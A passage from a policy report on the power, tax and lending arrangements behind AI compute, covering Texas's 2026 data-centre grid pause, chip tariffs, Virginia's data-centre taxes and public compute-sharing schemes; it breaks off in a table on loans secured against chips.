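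### The Texas law on very large users

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which answers to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, runs the grid that serves most of the state. That grid has few links to neighbouring grids, so Texas regulators have an unusual amount of control over it.

In 2025 ERCOT expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), when the highest demand in 2024 had been 86. Much of this growth might never happen, because a developer can ask for power in several places and build in only one. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, tries to identify the serious projects. It covers new or expanded connections for sites above 75 megawatts, and requires the developer to:

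- pay at least $100,000 for an initial study
- show that it has a right to use the land
- disclose any similar request in Texas that could lead it to change or drop this one
- commit money towards the power lines it will need
- give details of its backup generators

The law also covers curtailment, an ordered cut in a user's supply when the grid is short of power. Users that connect directly to high-voltage lines after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility curtail them when ERCOT has to cut customers off, though critical industrial and gas facilities are exempt. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can also order large users to run their backup generators or reduce their demand. Utility Dive notes that the law also has a voluntary scheme, in which users of 75 megawatts or more offer to cut their demand in an emergency. They get at least 24 hours' notice.

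Curtailment may cost an AI company less than waiting for a connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity, or about $270,000 an hour. At that rate, fifty hours of curtailment a year would cost about $14 million. A training run can stop and resume from its last saved weights, but a service with live customers would need to serve them from another site.

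ERCOT now offers companies something like this exchange. In June 2026 it announced a way for large users to connect if they let it curtail their electricity use whenever local lines are overloaded (ERCOT, 2026).

### The pause of August 2026

By August 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests to connect about 474 gigawatts of demand, over five times the record on its grid, and about 90% came from data centres. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection before any more could move forward. One reason he gave was that some data centres had failed to comply with a state survey of their water and power use (Abbott, 2026).

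ERCOT responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero, its first joint study of large projects, which was meant to replace slow and repetitive studies of individual projects. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most developers had put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter it, which comes to $50 million for a one-gigawatt site. ERCOT also stopped giving large data centres and cryptocurrency mines permission to switch on. Seventeen projects due by the end of the year had finished every other ERCOT procedure, and ERCOT expected their combined demand to reach 6,608 megawatts within five years.

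The pause left several groups alone:

- data centres already in operation, as Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* points out
- data centres and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 megawatts, though they had to answer questions for the audit
- factories and other large users
- probably, projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region and sites that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026)

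The size limit makes sense for a grid but is loose for AI. A 74-megawatt site could run about 58,000 H100 chips, ignoring the power needed for cooling. That is more than 70 times as many as a data centre abroad can rent to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need a US licence.

On 21 September Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to data centres. Some construction permits went through anyway, and the agency shut down its automated filing system, according to a Texas Tribune story in La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. One was an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre planned by SpaceX, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

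National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid approvals. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and discuss it with the commission on 17 December. Abbott lost re-election in November, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office in January.

ERCOT had already narrowed the queue in September, when it excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from Batch Zero. It provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and another 158, totalling 127.9 gigawatts, in a group that needs further study. The top tier alone would need nearly three-quarters of the most power the grid has ever supplied at once.

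The law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) argues that the audit is not a moratorium on building data centres. Developers could legally keep building, but a finished data centre is of little use without power. Abbott needed no new law to stop new grid connections. But his reasons concerned the grid, water and neighbours, and the pause treated AI training, ordinary cloud services and cryptocurrency mining alike. Existing sites kept running, so no developer lost compute it already had.

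The audit requires each developer to say who owns and controls its project or risk losing its connection, which gives Texas information that enforcers of chip rules often lack. By early December, 95% of projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Only six of more than 400 were open to publishing their individual answers. As in Malaysia, a building's owner may not know who uses the chips inside.

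The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* describes a proposal to extend a state law on critical infrastructure to large data centres, so that foreign actors can't use them to threaten the grid. If adopted, it could let Texas restrict a foreign company's data centre even if the company had obtained every chip lawfully.

### Federal orders and a county's vote

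In most other states, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) shares authority over large connections because it regulates electricity transmission between states. In October 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to consider national rules for users above 20 megawatts (POWER, *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*, 2026).

FERC acted through regional grid operators rather than writing a single national rule. On 18 June 2026 it ordered each operator under its authority to show that its rules dealt adequately with large users or propose changes, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). The same day it largely upheld an earlier order to PJM, the country's largest grid operator. PJM must offer new kinds of service to data centres that are beside power stations and agree to limit how much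 they draw from the grid. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) quotes Commissioner David LaCerte's warning that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

FERC's view of its authority leaves the states considerable power. In October it rejected most of PJM's plan for large users, which would have let PJM curtail power to those without matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. A federal policy to connect data centres faster may therefore still depend on the states to decide who loses power in a shortage.

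Local governments can stop a project before it reaches the grid operator. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The county doesn't control electricity, but it does control land use, and a company can't use a grid connection without a site to build on. Texas counties generally have no zoning powers, so opponents there have more reason to take their case to the state.

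When one county refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it elsewhere. Refusals would reduce total compute only if many places refused at about the same time, or if the alternative sites had long queues.

### Ways round the grid

A company can avoid the queue by generating power beside its data centre, an arrangement called behind-the-meter power. Lahoti and Suazo (2026) write in *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero* that Texas developers increasingly have to ask how much grid power a project needs, as well as whether it can connect. ERCOT says a site with no grid connection would generally fall outside its process, but in August K&L Gates was unsure whether Abbott's letter covered such sites (*Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit*, 2026).

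A company that needs its own power quickly for a large site usually chooses gas. It then depends on turbine makers instead of a grid operator. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and customers can wait years for one. Smaller machines may arrive sooner but usually burn more fuel for the same power. A site without a grid connection also needs spare machines to keep running during repairs.

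A site that generates its own electricity from gas also depends on a pipeline. At an assumed 50% efficiency, a one-gigawatt site would burn about 4.5 million cubic metres of gas a day, far more than it could practically store. The pipeline company could interrupt its gas supply much as a utility could interrupt its electricity.

Turbines also need air permits, so Abbott's September order could delay projects that his grid pause didn't cover. In Memphis, xAI used gas turbines at its first Colossus site, and the county health department had to decide whether to permit them, which gave it a say in how fast the company could grow. The department approved 15 turbines in July 2025.

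Reopening a closed power station avoids the wait for new turbines, but few closed stations are suitable. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, had closed in 2019. The reactor can produce about 835 megawatts, less than Colossus 2 would need at full load. Constellation decides who gets the contract, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to approve the restart. PJM also keeps its role, because the electricity will travel over its grid.

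A data centre can instead connect directly to a power station that is already running. This may be quick, but it leaves less electricity for everyone else. Senate Bill 6 therefore gives ERCOT 120 days to study most such arrangements and the commission another 60 days to approve them, reject them or set conditions. If the commission doesn't decide in that time, the arrangement goes ahead. As a condition, the commission can require the data centre to use less electricity during certain events, so a company that buys a power station's output may not control that output in an emergency.

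The remaining option is to build the data centre where power is available. Sending questions and answers across an ocean costs far less than building a power line, and training doesn't have to happen near customers. OpenAI had power for the first 147 megawatts of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, within 13 months. Colt, another operator, took six years from buying land to opening a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai. A company that can choose between countries has a strong bargaining position until it builds, but then the host state has the advantage because the company can't move the data centre.

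### Selling electricity as compute

Countries with cheap electricity have long exported some of it as aluminium, which takes a lot of power to smelt. Selling compute lets them export electricity without shipping anything. A 100-megawatt data centre uses about 73 million kilowatt-hours a month, so monthly revenue of nearly $200 million works out at about $2.70 per kilowatt-hour, many times the usual price of electricity.

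Most of that money pays for the chips and other equipment. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, electricity costs less than 5% of an American data centre's revenue, whereas it is often about a third of the cost of smelting aluminium. Cheap power is therefore a smaller advantage in selling compute than in selling aluminium. A country gains more by supplying power quickly than by supplying it cheaply, and it still needs somebody to supply the chips.

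The Gulf states have energy and capital but depend on the United States for chips. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). By the end of 2025, OpenAI's Abilene site was running about 100,000 chips on a little over 200 megawatts. At that power per chip, 500,000 chips need about one gigawatt, so filling the campus would take around five years of imports even if every chip went there.

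Washington could slow the project by withholding chips, however much electricity the Emirates had. Once the campus was running, the Emirates could threaten to cut its electricity. Doing so would hurt the foreign companies that relied on the campus, but it would also reduce the Emirates' income and damage their reputation with investors.

Egan worries that countries with energy, capital and fewer regulatory delays could overtake the United States in compute, and recommends partnerships with safeguards. Overtaking it would require a large shift, because the United States had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Its position in attracting new projects is less secure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank it second of the ten countries they compare, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth. The Emirates, ranked first, would fall to sixth if a long regional war delayed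 construction and raised insurance costs.

China sells electricity abroad indirectly, through AI services. Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI charge foreign customers by the token for their models' answers. When a model runs in a Chinese data centre, the customer is in effect buying Chinese electricity and chip time, although only text crosses the border. US controls on chip exports don't stop a French company from buying those answers. The customer's government can block the service or limit what personal data it receives, and the Chinese government can order the developer to stop selling.

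Both companies also publish their model weights. A customer that runs the model in Frankfurt uses German electricity and owes the developer little or nothing, so China has exported only the weights.

Chinese companies also import electricity in the form of compute when they rent chips in Malaysia and elsewhere. At the lowest estimate, the chips they rent would draw about 850 megawatts if all of them were H100s. China generates far more electricity than any other country, so a power shortage is unlikely to be why they rent so much abroad.

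### Is power the binding constraint?

Many people in the industry believe power is the main limit on the growth of AI compute. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now". In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in.

The high cost of delay supports this view, but it doesn't show that power is the only thing in short supply, because a year's delay would be expensive whether the missing part was a substation or a shipment of processors. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that chips typically arrive near the end of construction, and they describe chips piling up in warehouses as a future possibility. If power were already the only shortage, such piles should be common.

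Memory is also scarce. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire chip output for 2026. There are only two other major suppliers, and they also sell to a buyer's competitors. A company short of grid power has more options, because it can pay more for its own generators or build in another country.

The absence of idle chips doesn't prove that companies have enough power, because they order chips to match the buildings they expect to have. A developer that can't get a grid connection may never order the chips, in which case a lack of power would look like weak demand for chips. Companies may also be short of chips and power at the same time.

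Whether electricity or chips limit AI more seems to vary by country. Power and permits are probably the tighter limit in Germany and much of the United States, while Chinese developers need chips more than electricity, and the Gulf states need American permission to import chips. The 17 projects that ERCOT held back could provide better evidence about Texas. The grid was probably holding back those built for AI if they fill with chips soon after they get power, but not if they stay half empty for months.

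## Which of these resources can be taxed, and by whom?

To tax a resource, officials must be able to measure it, put a price on it and reach someone who can pay, and the payer must not be able to move or hide it easily. Grain met these conditions while gold mostly didn't, and compute, data and energy differ just as much.

### Chips at the border

The easiest time to tax a chip is when it crosses a border, because the importer has to declare what it is and what it cost. Since 15 January 2026, the United States has charged a 25% tariff on a few advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The tariff covers only three customs categories of computing equipment and parts, and within those, only chips whose performance and memory bandwidth fall within certain ranges (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

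Hardly anyone who uses these chips in America pays the tariff, because it exempts chips for US data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, public bodies, consumer electronics and civil industry. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the taxed goods as those not intended for use in the United States. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that must pass through American laboratories on their way to China under export licences. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that this tariff allows no such refund.

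The tariff grew out of a bargain with the chipmakers. *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD said they would pay the government 15% of their chip sales in China, apparently sales of older models. President Trump later said that Nvidia could sell the H200 there if the government took 25%. Jacobs, in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*, describes the tariff as a way to turn that deal into law.

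The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and The Korea Herald's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* reports that legal experts questioned whether a government cut of chip sales to China would break that ban. The government's case is stronger with a tariff, which is formally a tax on imports and which a 1962 trade law lets the president impose for national security. But the chips enter the country only because the government insists on testing them there, and the exemptions spare nearly everyone except exporters, so a court that looked at the tariff's effect could still see a tax on exports. The government could reply that the chips are made in Taiwan and that any country may tax foreign goods at its border. Nvidia and AMD had little reason to sue, since the government could have refused them the sales altogether.

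A 25% tariff on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter would yield up to $600 million. The tariff has applied to very little since Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China.

Far more money is at stake in the exemption for American data centres. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of it by 1 July 2026 but had not published one by 27 August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimated in June that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association lobbies for technology companies, so its estimate is probably at the high end. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also said he wants a broad chip tariff that exempts companies committed to manufacturing in America (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

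### Data centres

A finished data centre is easy to tax because it can't leave, but American states compete to attract new ones by offering tax breaks. According to WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers begin data center tax exemption review*, 36 states exempt data centres from sales tax, and 23 of them require new jobs in return. Under Virginia's standard agreement, an operator must invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. It needs only one agreement per locality, however many sites it has there.

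Virginia's legislative auditor found that the state's sales and use tax exemption saved data centres $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year and returned about 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar the state gave up (Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). Data centres received 53% of Virginia's spending on business incentives over a decade, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). By the 2025 fiscal year the annual saving had doubled to $1.94 billion, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which relies on unchecked reports from operators.

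Counties do much better than the state because they tax the same computers as business property. Loudoun County expects nearly $1.3 billion from this tax in its current budget, or 40% of its general fund, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026), which is critical of the exemption. The county still voted in September to pause new applications.

Whether the exemption is worth its cost depends mostly on how many data centres would have come without it. The Department of Taxation assumes that only 10% of the investment would have. It estimates that two years of investment will bring $5.35 billion in state and local taxes over five years, against $3.23 billion of sales tax forgone. Those figures also show how large the share would have to be for the exemption to lose money:

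- with the exemption, Virginia and its localities gain 5.35 − 3.23 = $2.11 billion (the unrounded figures give this total)
- without it, they gain the share that comes anyway × (5.35 + 3.23)
- the two are equal when that share is 2.11 ÷ 8.58, or about 25%

If the department is right that 10% of Virginia's data centres would exist without the exemption, the exemption leaves the state and its localities $1.25 billion better off. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) puts the share in Georgia at 70%, and says that state's exemption cost $474.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year. If 70% were right for Virginia, its exemption would cost the state and its localities about $3.9 billion.

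Neither percentage is a direct measurement. Virginia's comes from a 2019 review by the legislative auditor, but a later review put the share that depends on the exemption as high as 100%. Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB (2026), reported that the state's auditors had to correct their first report because it overstated the economic gains. Because delay is so expensive, long waits for power have probably made exemptions less important than they were in 2019.

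### Electricity

In 2026, Virginia's lawmakers considered ending the exemption but kept it and taxed data centres' electricity use instead. The budget containing the tax became law on 29 June, according to The National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028 under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026).

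This tax on electricity use is easy to collect because the meters already exist. The utility adds it to the bill, and whoever pays the bill owes the tax, so the state doesn't need to know who owns the chips. Companies can't avoid it by leaving the grid, since those that generate their own power must report their use and pay the same rate.

The state may keep at most $600 million a year from the tax and has to refund the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Revenue reaches that cap when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Consumption above that level brings the state no more revenue and only changes how the operators divide a fixed bill, which weakens their incentive to save power.

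Even at the cap, the tax would recover less than a third of what the sales tax exemption cost in the 2025 fiscal year. A committee of lawmakers has until 15 December 2026 to recommend other ways of raising revenue from data centres.

### Digital services and data

Data are much harder to tax than buildings or electricity. Most data never have a price because people hand them over while using a free service. Ownership of data is also easy to move. *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, points out that multinational companies can transfer their digital assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). The profits appear there, wherever the users live.

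Many European countries introduced digital services taxes, which apply to what a company earns from users and not to the data it collects. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes such a tax as typically a percentage of subscription fees or of the value of transactions. At an assumed rate of 3%, a company with €500 million of subscription revenue in a country would owe €15 million, even if its servers and data were all abroad. The tax office can get the amount and the customer's address from an invoice, but not from a copied file.

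But revenue is only a rough measure of the value of data. A company owes nothing extra when it uses its customers' data to improve a product it sells elsewhere, and it has to pay even if it makes a loss. These taxes also fall mostly on American companies, and the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to withdraw the taxes. A small country may have the legal right to tax a foreign company but decide that the tax isn't worth a trade dispute.

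Korinek and Lockwood see one case for taxing data more directly. A unique dataset can earn its holder a rent, meaning income above what was needed to get someone to create it. Taxing only the rent wouldn't discourage anyone from creating more. But it is hard to tell how much of the income is rent, especially when the holder uses the data itself and never sells them, as a carmaker does with its driving records. Reddit's data at least have a price, because Reddit sells them to AI developers.

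### Taxing compute or what models produce

Proposals for new AI taxes mostly respond to the fear that AI will replace workers, whose wages provide much of today's tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a government could raise from taxes on labour:

maximum labour tax ÷ output = (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 + *e* × (1 − *a*))

Here *a* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *e* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay. If *e* is 0.5 and capital's share is 40%, the limit is about 46% of output. If capital's share rises to 90%, the limit drops below 10%. The model assumes that machines take over most work, which may not happen, but the falling limit shows why economists want another tax base ready.

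Compute is an obvious candidate because it is easy to measure, but Korinek and Lockwood advise against relying on a compute tax while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They draw on work by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government should generally avoid taxing the inputs businesses use. Suppose a tax makes compute more expensive and a drug company goes back to a slower method of screening molecules. The country then gets fewer drugs from the same resources, and the government collects nothing on the compute the company didn't use. A tax on what people buy raises money without pushing companies into worse methods.

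They allow several exceptions. A tax on chipmakers' monopoly profits wouldn't have this drawback, because those profits are also rents. A tax on machines that replace workers could encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead, though it would no longer have this effect once labour had lost most of its value. Compute taxes would also become important if AI systems came to use much of the economy's output for their own purposes, since a tax on human consumption wouldn't cover that output.

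For the nearer future, Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing AI output when a consumer buys it. Irwin and colleagues develop this into a "token tax", a percentage added to the price of the tokens a model processes. They want cloud providers to check the AI companies' figures and report the tax due, because the providers already record what runs on their machines. If a provider couldn't verify the number of tokens, it would assume a typical number for that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model.

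Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax highly for auditability but concede that the first two checks are unsolved problems. An AI company can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and some models generate long reasoning that customers never see. Applying ordinary sales tax or value-added tax to the customer's bill would be simpler because it needs no token count. It would miss free services, but so would any other tax set as a percentage of the price.

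Both papers would exempt businesses, for the efficiency reason above. The token tax would therefore not fully address the worry that inspired it. A bank that replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot is a business customer, so it would owe nothing on the chatbot's tokens. The government would have to recover the lost income tax elsewhere, for example from a general tax on consumption.

A tax on computation, measured in the number of operations, would be easier to audit. But a developer that found a way to produce the same answers with half the operations would pay half the tax. It could also move the work to an untaxed country and send the answers back over the internet. A token tax would be charged where the customer is, so moving the data centre wouldn't avoid it. Customers could still avoid it by running an open model on their own chips, and Irwin and colleagues suggest registering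 advanced chips to find those who do.

### One data centre, three taxes

The table uses the example of a 100-megawatt data centre in Virginia with 78,000 H200 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. The chip count ignores the power needed for cooling. The data centre runs at 90% of full load, as Uptime Institute (2026), a data centre research organisation, assumes when calculating the electricity tax. An AI developer rents the whole site and sells 50 trillion tokens a year to consumers at an assumed $10 per million. The chip tax is the current tariff without its exemptions, and the output tax is hypothetical.

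| | Chips | Electricity | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | $7,500 per chip (25%) | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1 per million tokens (10%) |
| Amount taxed | 78,000 chips | 788 million kilowatt-hours a year | 50 trillion tokens a year |
| Tax due | $585 million, once | $8.7 million a year | $50 million a year |
| Who collects it | US customs, from the importer | Virginia, through the utility | The customer's government, from the developer |
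| How to reduce it | Claim an exemption or build abroad | Use more efficient chips or choose another state | Use longer tokens or sell to businesses |

The chip tax is by far the largest, but this owner wouldn't pay it, because the chips are for an American data centre. Virginia would also waive its sales tax. At the rate implied by the state's figures, about 5.9%, that would save the owner around $137 million on the chips. Over the five years the equipment typically lasts, the saving works out to about $27 million a year, more than three times the electricity tax.

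The electricity tax is too small to drive the owner away. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate, opening a year late would cost a site of this size as much as 63 years of Virginia's tax. The state could probably tax existing sites considerably more before their owners moved them, though owners can compare states again whenever they replace their servers.

The developer owes the output tax, perhaps to dozens of governments, while the data centre's owner owes none because it sells computing time rather than answers. A government that can't make a foreign developer pay could still collect the tax from local banks and card companies as they process customers' payments.

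## How are these resources lent, and does safety research get a share?

The owner of an AI chip can lend it remotely, without handing it over. Governments can therefore share compute quite easily with people who couldn't otherwise afford it, including AI safety researchers.

### Lending by the hour

A lender can divide a data centre's capacity into chip-hours and lend each borrower only what their project needs. It can issue these hours as credit that expires on a set date, and end the loan early by closing the account. Lending chips that would otherwise sit idle costs little more than the electricity they use.

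Limiting the loan to one purpose is harder, because the lender has to trust the borrower's reports or monitor what they run. Closing the account also doesn't take back a model the borrower has already trained.

A lender of data can't cut off a borrower who already has a copy. Holders of sensitive data therefore often let researchers analyze it without giving them a copy. In OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying patient records, researchers write their analysis code using made-up data. The system then runs the code on the real records where they are stored, and staff check the results before releasing them.

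This kind of supervised access works better for producing a table of averages than for training AI. A trained model may reproduce parts of its training data, and nobody can check for this by reading its weights. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) includes federated learning among ways of sharing AI resources. In federated learning, several holders keep their own data. Each trains a copy of the model on that data and sends only the changes to the weights to a coordinator, which combines them. This reduces the risk of exposing the data, but the changes can still reveal something about it.

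Borrowed electricity isn't returned either, but the borrower keeps no copy to misuse. Utilities build their grids for the few hours of highest demand and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Under a flexible contract, a data centre uses that spare capacity and agrees to draw less power when the grid is short. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand in this way if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, equal to about 22 hours at full load. The study didn't test whether local lines could carry the extra power.

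### Five public schemes

| Scheme | Who can apply | What the user pays | Size of one loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | US-based researchers and educators | Nothing | Start-up awards of up to 3 months; full projects of 12 months |
| UK AI Research Resource | Researchers, companies and other organisations in the UK | Nothing | Up to 10,000 chip-hours on the basic route; up to 1.4 million on the largest |
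| EU AI factories | Mainly start-ups and small companies | Nothing | Up to 5,000 chip-hours for a trial; more than 50,000 for large projects |
| India's compute portal | Recognised start-ups, established researchers, small companies, government bodies | About $0.67 to $0.95 per chip-hour | Automatic approval below 5,000 chip-hours; a committee decides above that |
| China's compute vouchers | Mostly start-ups and small companies; rules vary by city | The rest of the bill, at least 40% for a start-up in Shenzhen | Typically $140,000 to $200,000 |

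The American scheme, NAIRR, connects researchers to computing provided by public centres and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. It began as a two-year pilot in January 2024, but the National Science Foundation (NSF) is making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF counts more than 800 research projects so far. NAIRR's first call, in 2024, was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so the scheme has included safety research from the start. Applicants submit a three-page proposal, and start-up requests get a decision within two weeks, according to Granted AI, a grant-listing site.

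Bruch (2026) reports that NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. That money pays for coordination and support, so most of the compute has to come from partners and other budgets. A partner that needs its chips for its own work could contribute less next year.

Britain owns the machines it lends. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100, in the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a basic access route that offers up to 10,000 chip-hours within three months, enough to run four or five chips continuously. Small companies can ask for twice as much, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

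Before it closed in July 2026, the UK government's *AI Open Access call* offered larger projects up to 1.4 million chip-hours each, enough to run 160 chips for a year. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the training compute at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk. The call favoured scientific fields such as nuclear fusion, medicine and materials. A safety researcher would have had to fit a project into one of those fields or apply through a smaller route.

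The whole of Isambard-AI is small compared with a leading developer's cluster. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's Abilene site had about 18 times as many chips, of a newer type more than twice as fast. The UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity* describes a £1 billion commitment to expand the country's public compute twenty-fold in five years. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power would grow twenty-fold in a little over two years.

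The EU's 19 AI factories are support centres linked to public supercomputers. The largest of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI.

### Cheap chips that nobody uses

India has more chips on offer than Britain. Private companies install them, and the government discounts the rent instead of buying the chips itself (The Indian Express, *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*, 2026). The Press Information Bureau gave the price as 65 rupees an hour in February 2026, and Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) converts the range of prices on offer to between $0.67 and $0.95.

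Many of the chips were idle. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users and found that 15,114 of about 40,000 chips were in use. By June the pool had grown to more than 45,000 chips, but only 237 projects had used it by August, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026).

The Takshashila Institution suspects the approval process is to blame. Start-ups must show experience in AI, and researchers need an h-index of at least 5, or five papers with at least five citations each. These rules keep out many newcomers, who have the least money for commercial chips. The cause could also be a shortage of data, staff or customers. Start-up executives and cloud experts told Business Standard (2026) that cheap compute alone was unlikely to close India's gap in AI ability.

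Chinese cities mostly provide compute by giving companies vouchers to spend on time in a data centre. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) puts a typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, although Zhejiang province has offered up to about $1.1 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $140,000 would rent eight chips for a year. Shenzhen set aside 500 million yuan (about $68 million) a year and covers up to 60% of a start-up's bill, according to News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

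The vouchers also help to fill data centres that China built in its western regions, where power is cheap. Some were running at 20 to 30% of capacity, according to Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption*. At the same time, developers complained that they couldn't get good chips. A shortage can exist alongside idle chips because a chip in the wrong place or of the wrong kind is no use to a company training a large model. An analyst quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* said vouchers lower the cost but "won't help with the scarcity of the resources".

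A lender can subsidise access to finished models instead of lending chips. In July 2026 a Beijing development zone began covering up to 65% of what local companies pay to use such models, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). This helps companies that want to use a model's output, but doesn't suit researchers who need to modify the model.

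### Borrowing money against chips

Private lenders also finance compute, by lending money and taking the chips as security. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, was the first to do this on a large scale. It borrowed up to $2.3 billion in August 2023 and arranged another $7.5 billion in May 2024, at interest rates above 10%. The loans worked roughly as follows:

1. A customer such as Microsoft signed a contract to rent chips for several years.
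2. CoreWeave set up a subsidiary to own the chips and receive the customer's payments.
3. The lenders promised the subsidiary a sum, which it drew in stages to buy the chips.
4. The customer's payments went first to running costs and the lenders, and CoreWeave kept what was left.

If the subsidiary stops paying, the lenders can take its chips, its rights under the customer's contract, or the subsidiary itself. Taking the subsidiary is usually the best choice because the machines keep running and the customer keeps paying. Lenders who removed the chips would lose the customer, and export rules would limit whom they could sell the chips to.

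Chips make poor security because they lose value quickly. The price of renting an H100 fell from as much as $8 an hour in 2023 to around $2 by late 2024. Suppose a lender advances 80% of the price of a $30,000 chip, and the borrower repays the loan in equal parts over five years:

| Years after purchase | Loan still owed | Chip's value if it falls 30% a year | Chip's value if it falls 40% a year |
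|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19,200 | $21,000 | $18,000 |
| 2 | $14,400 | $14,700 | $10,800 |
| 3 | $9,600 | $10,290 | $6,480 |
| 4 | $4,800 | $7,203 | $3,888 |

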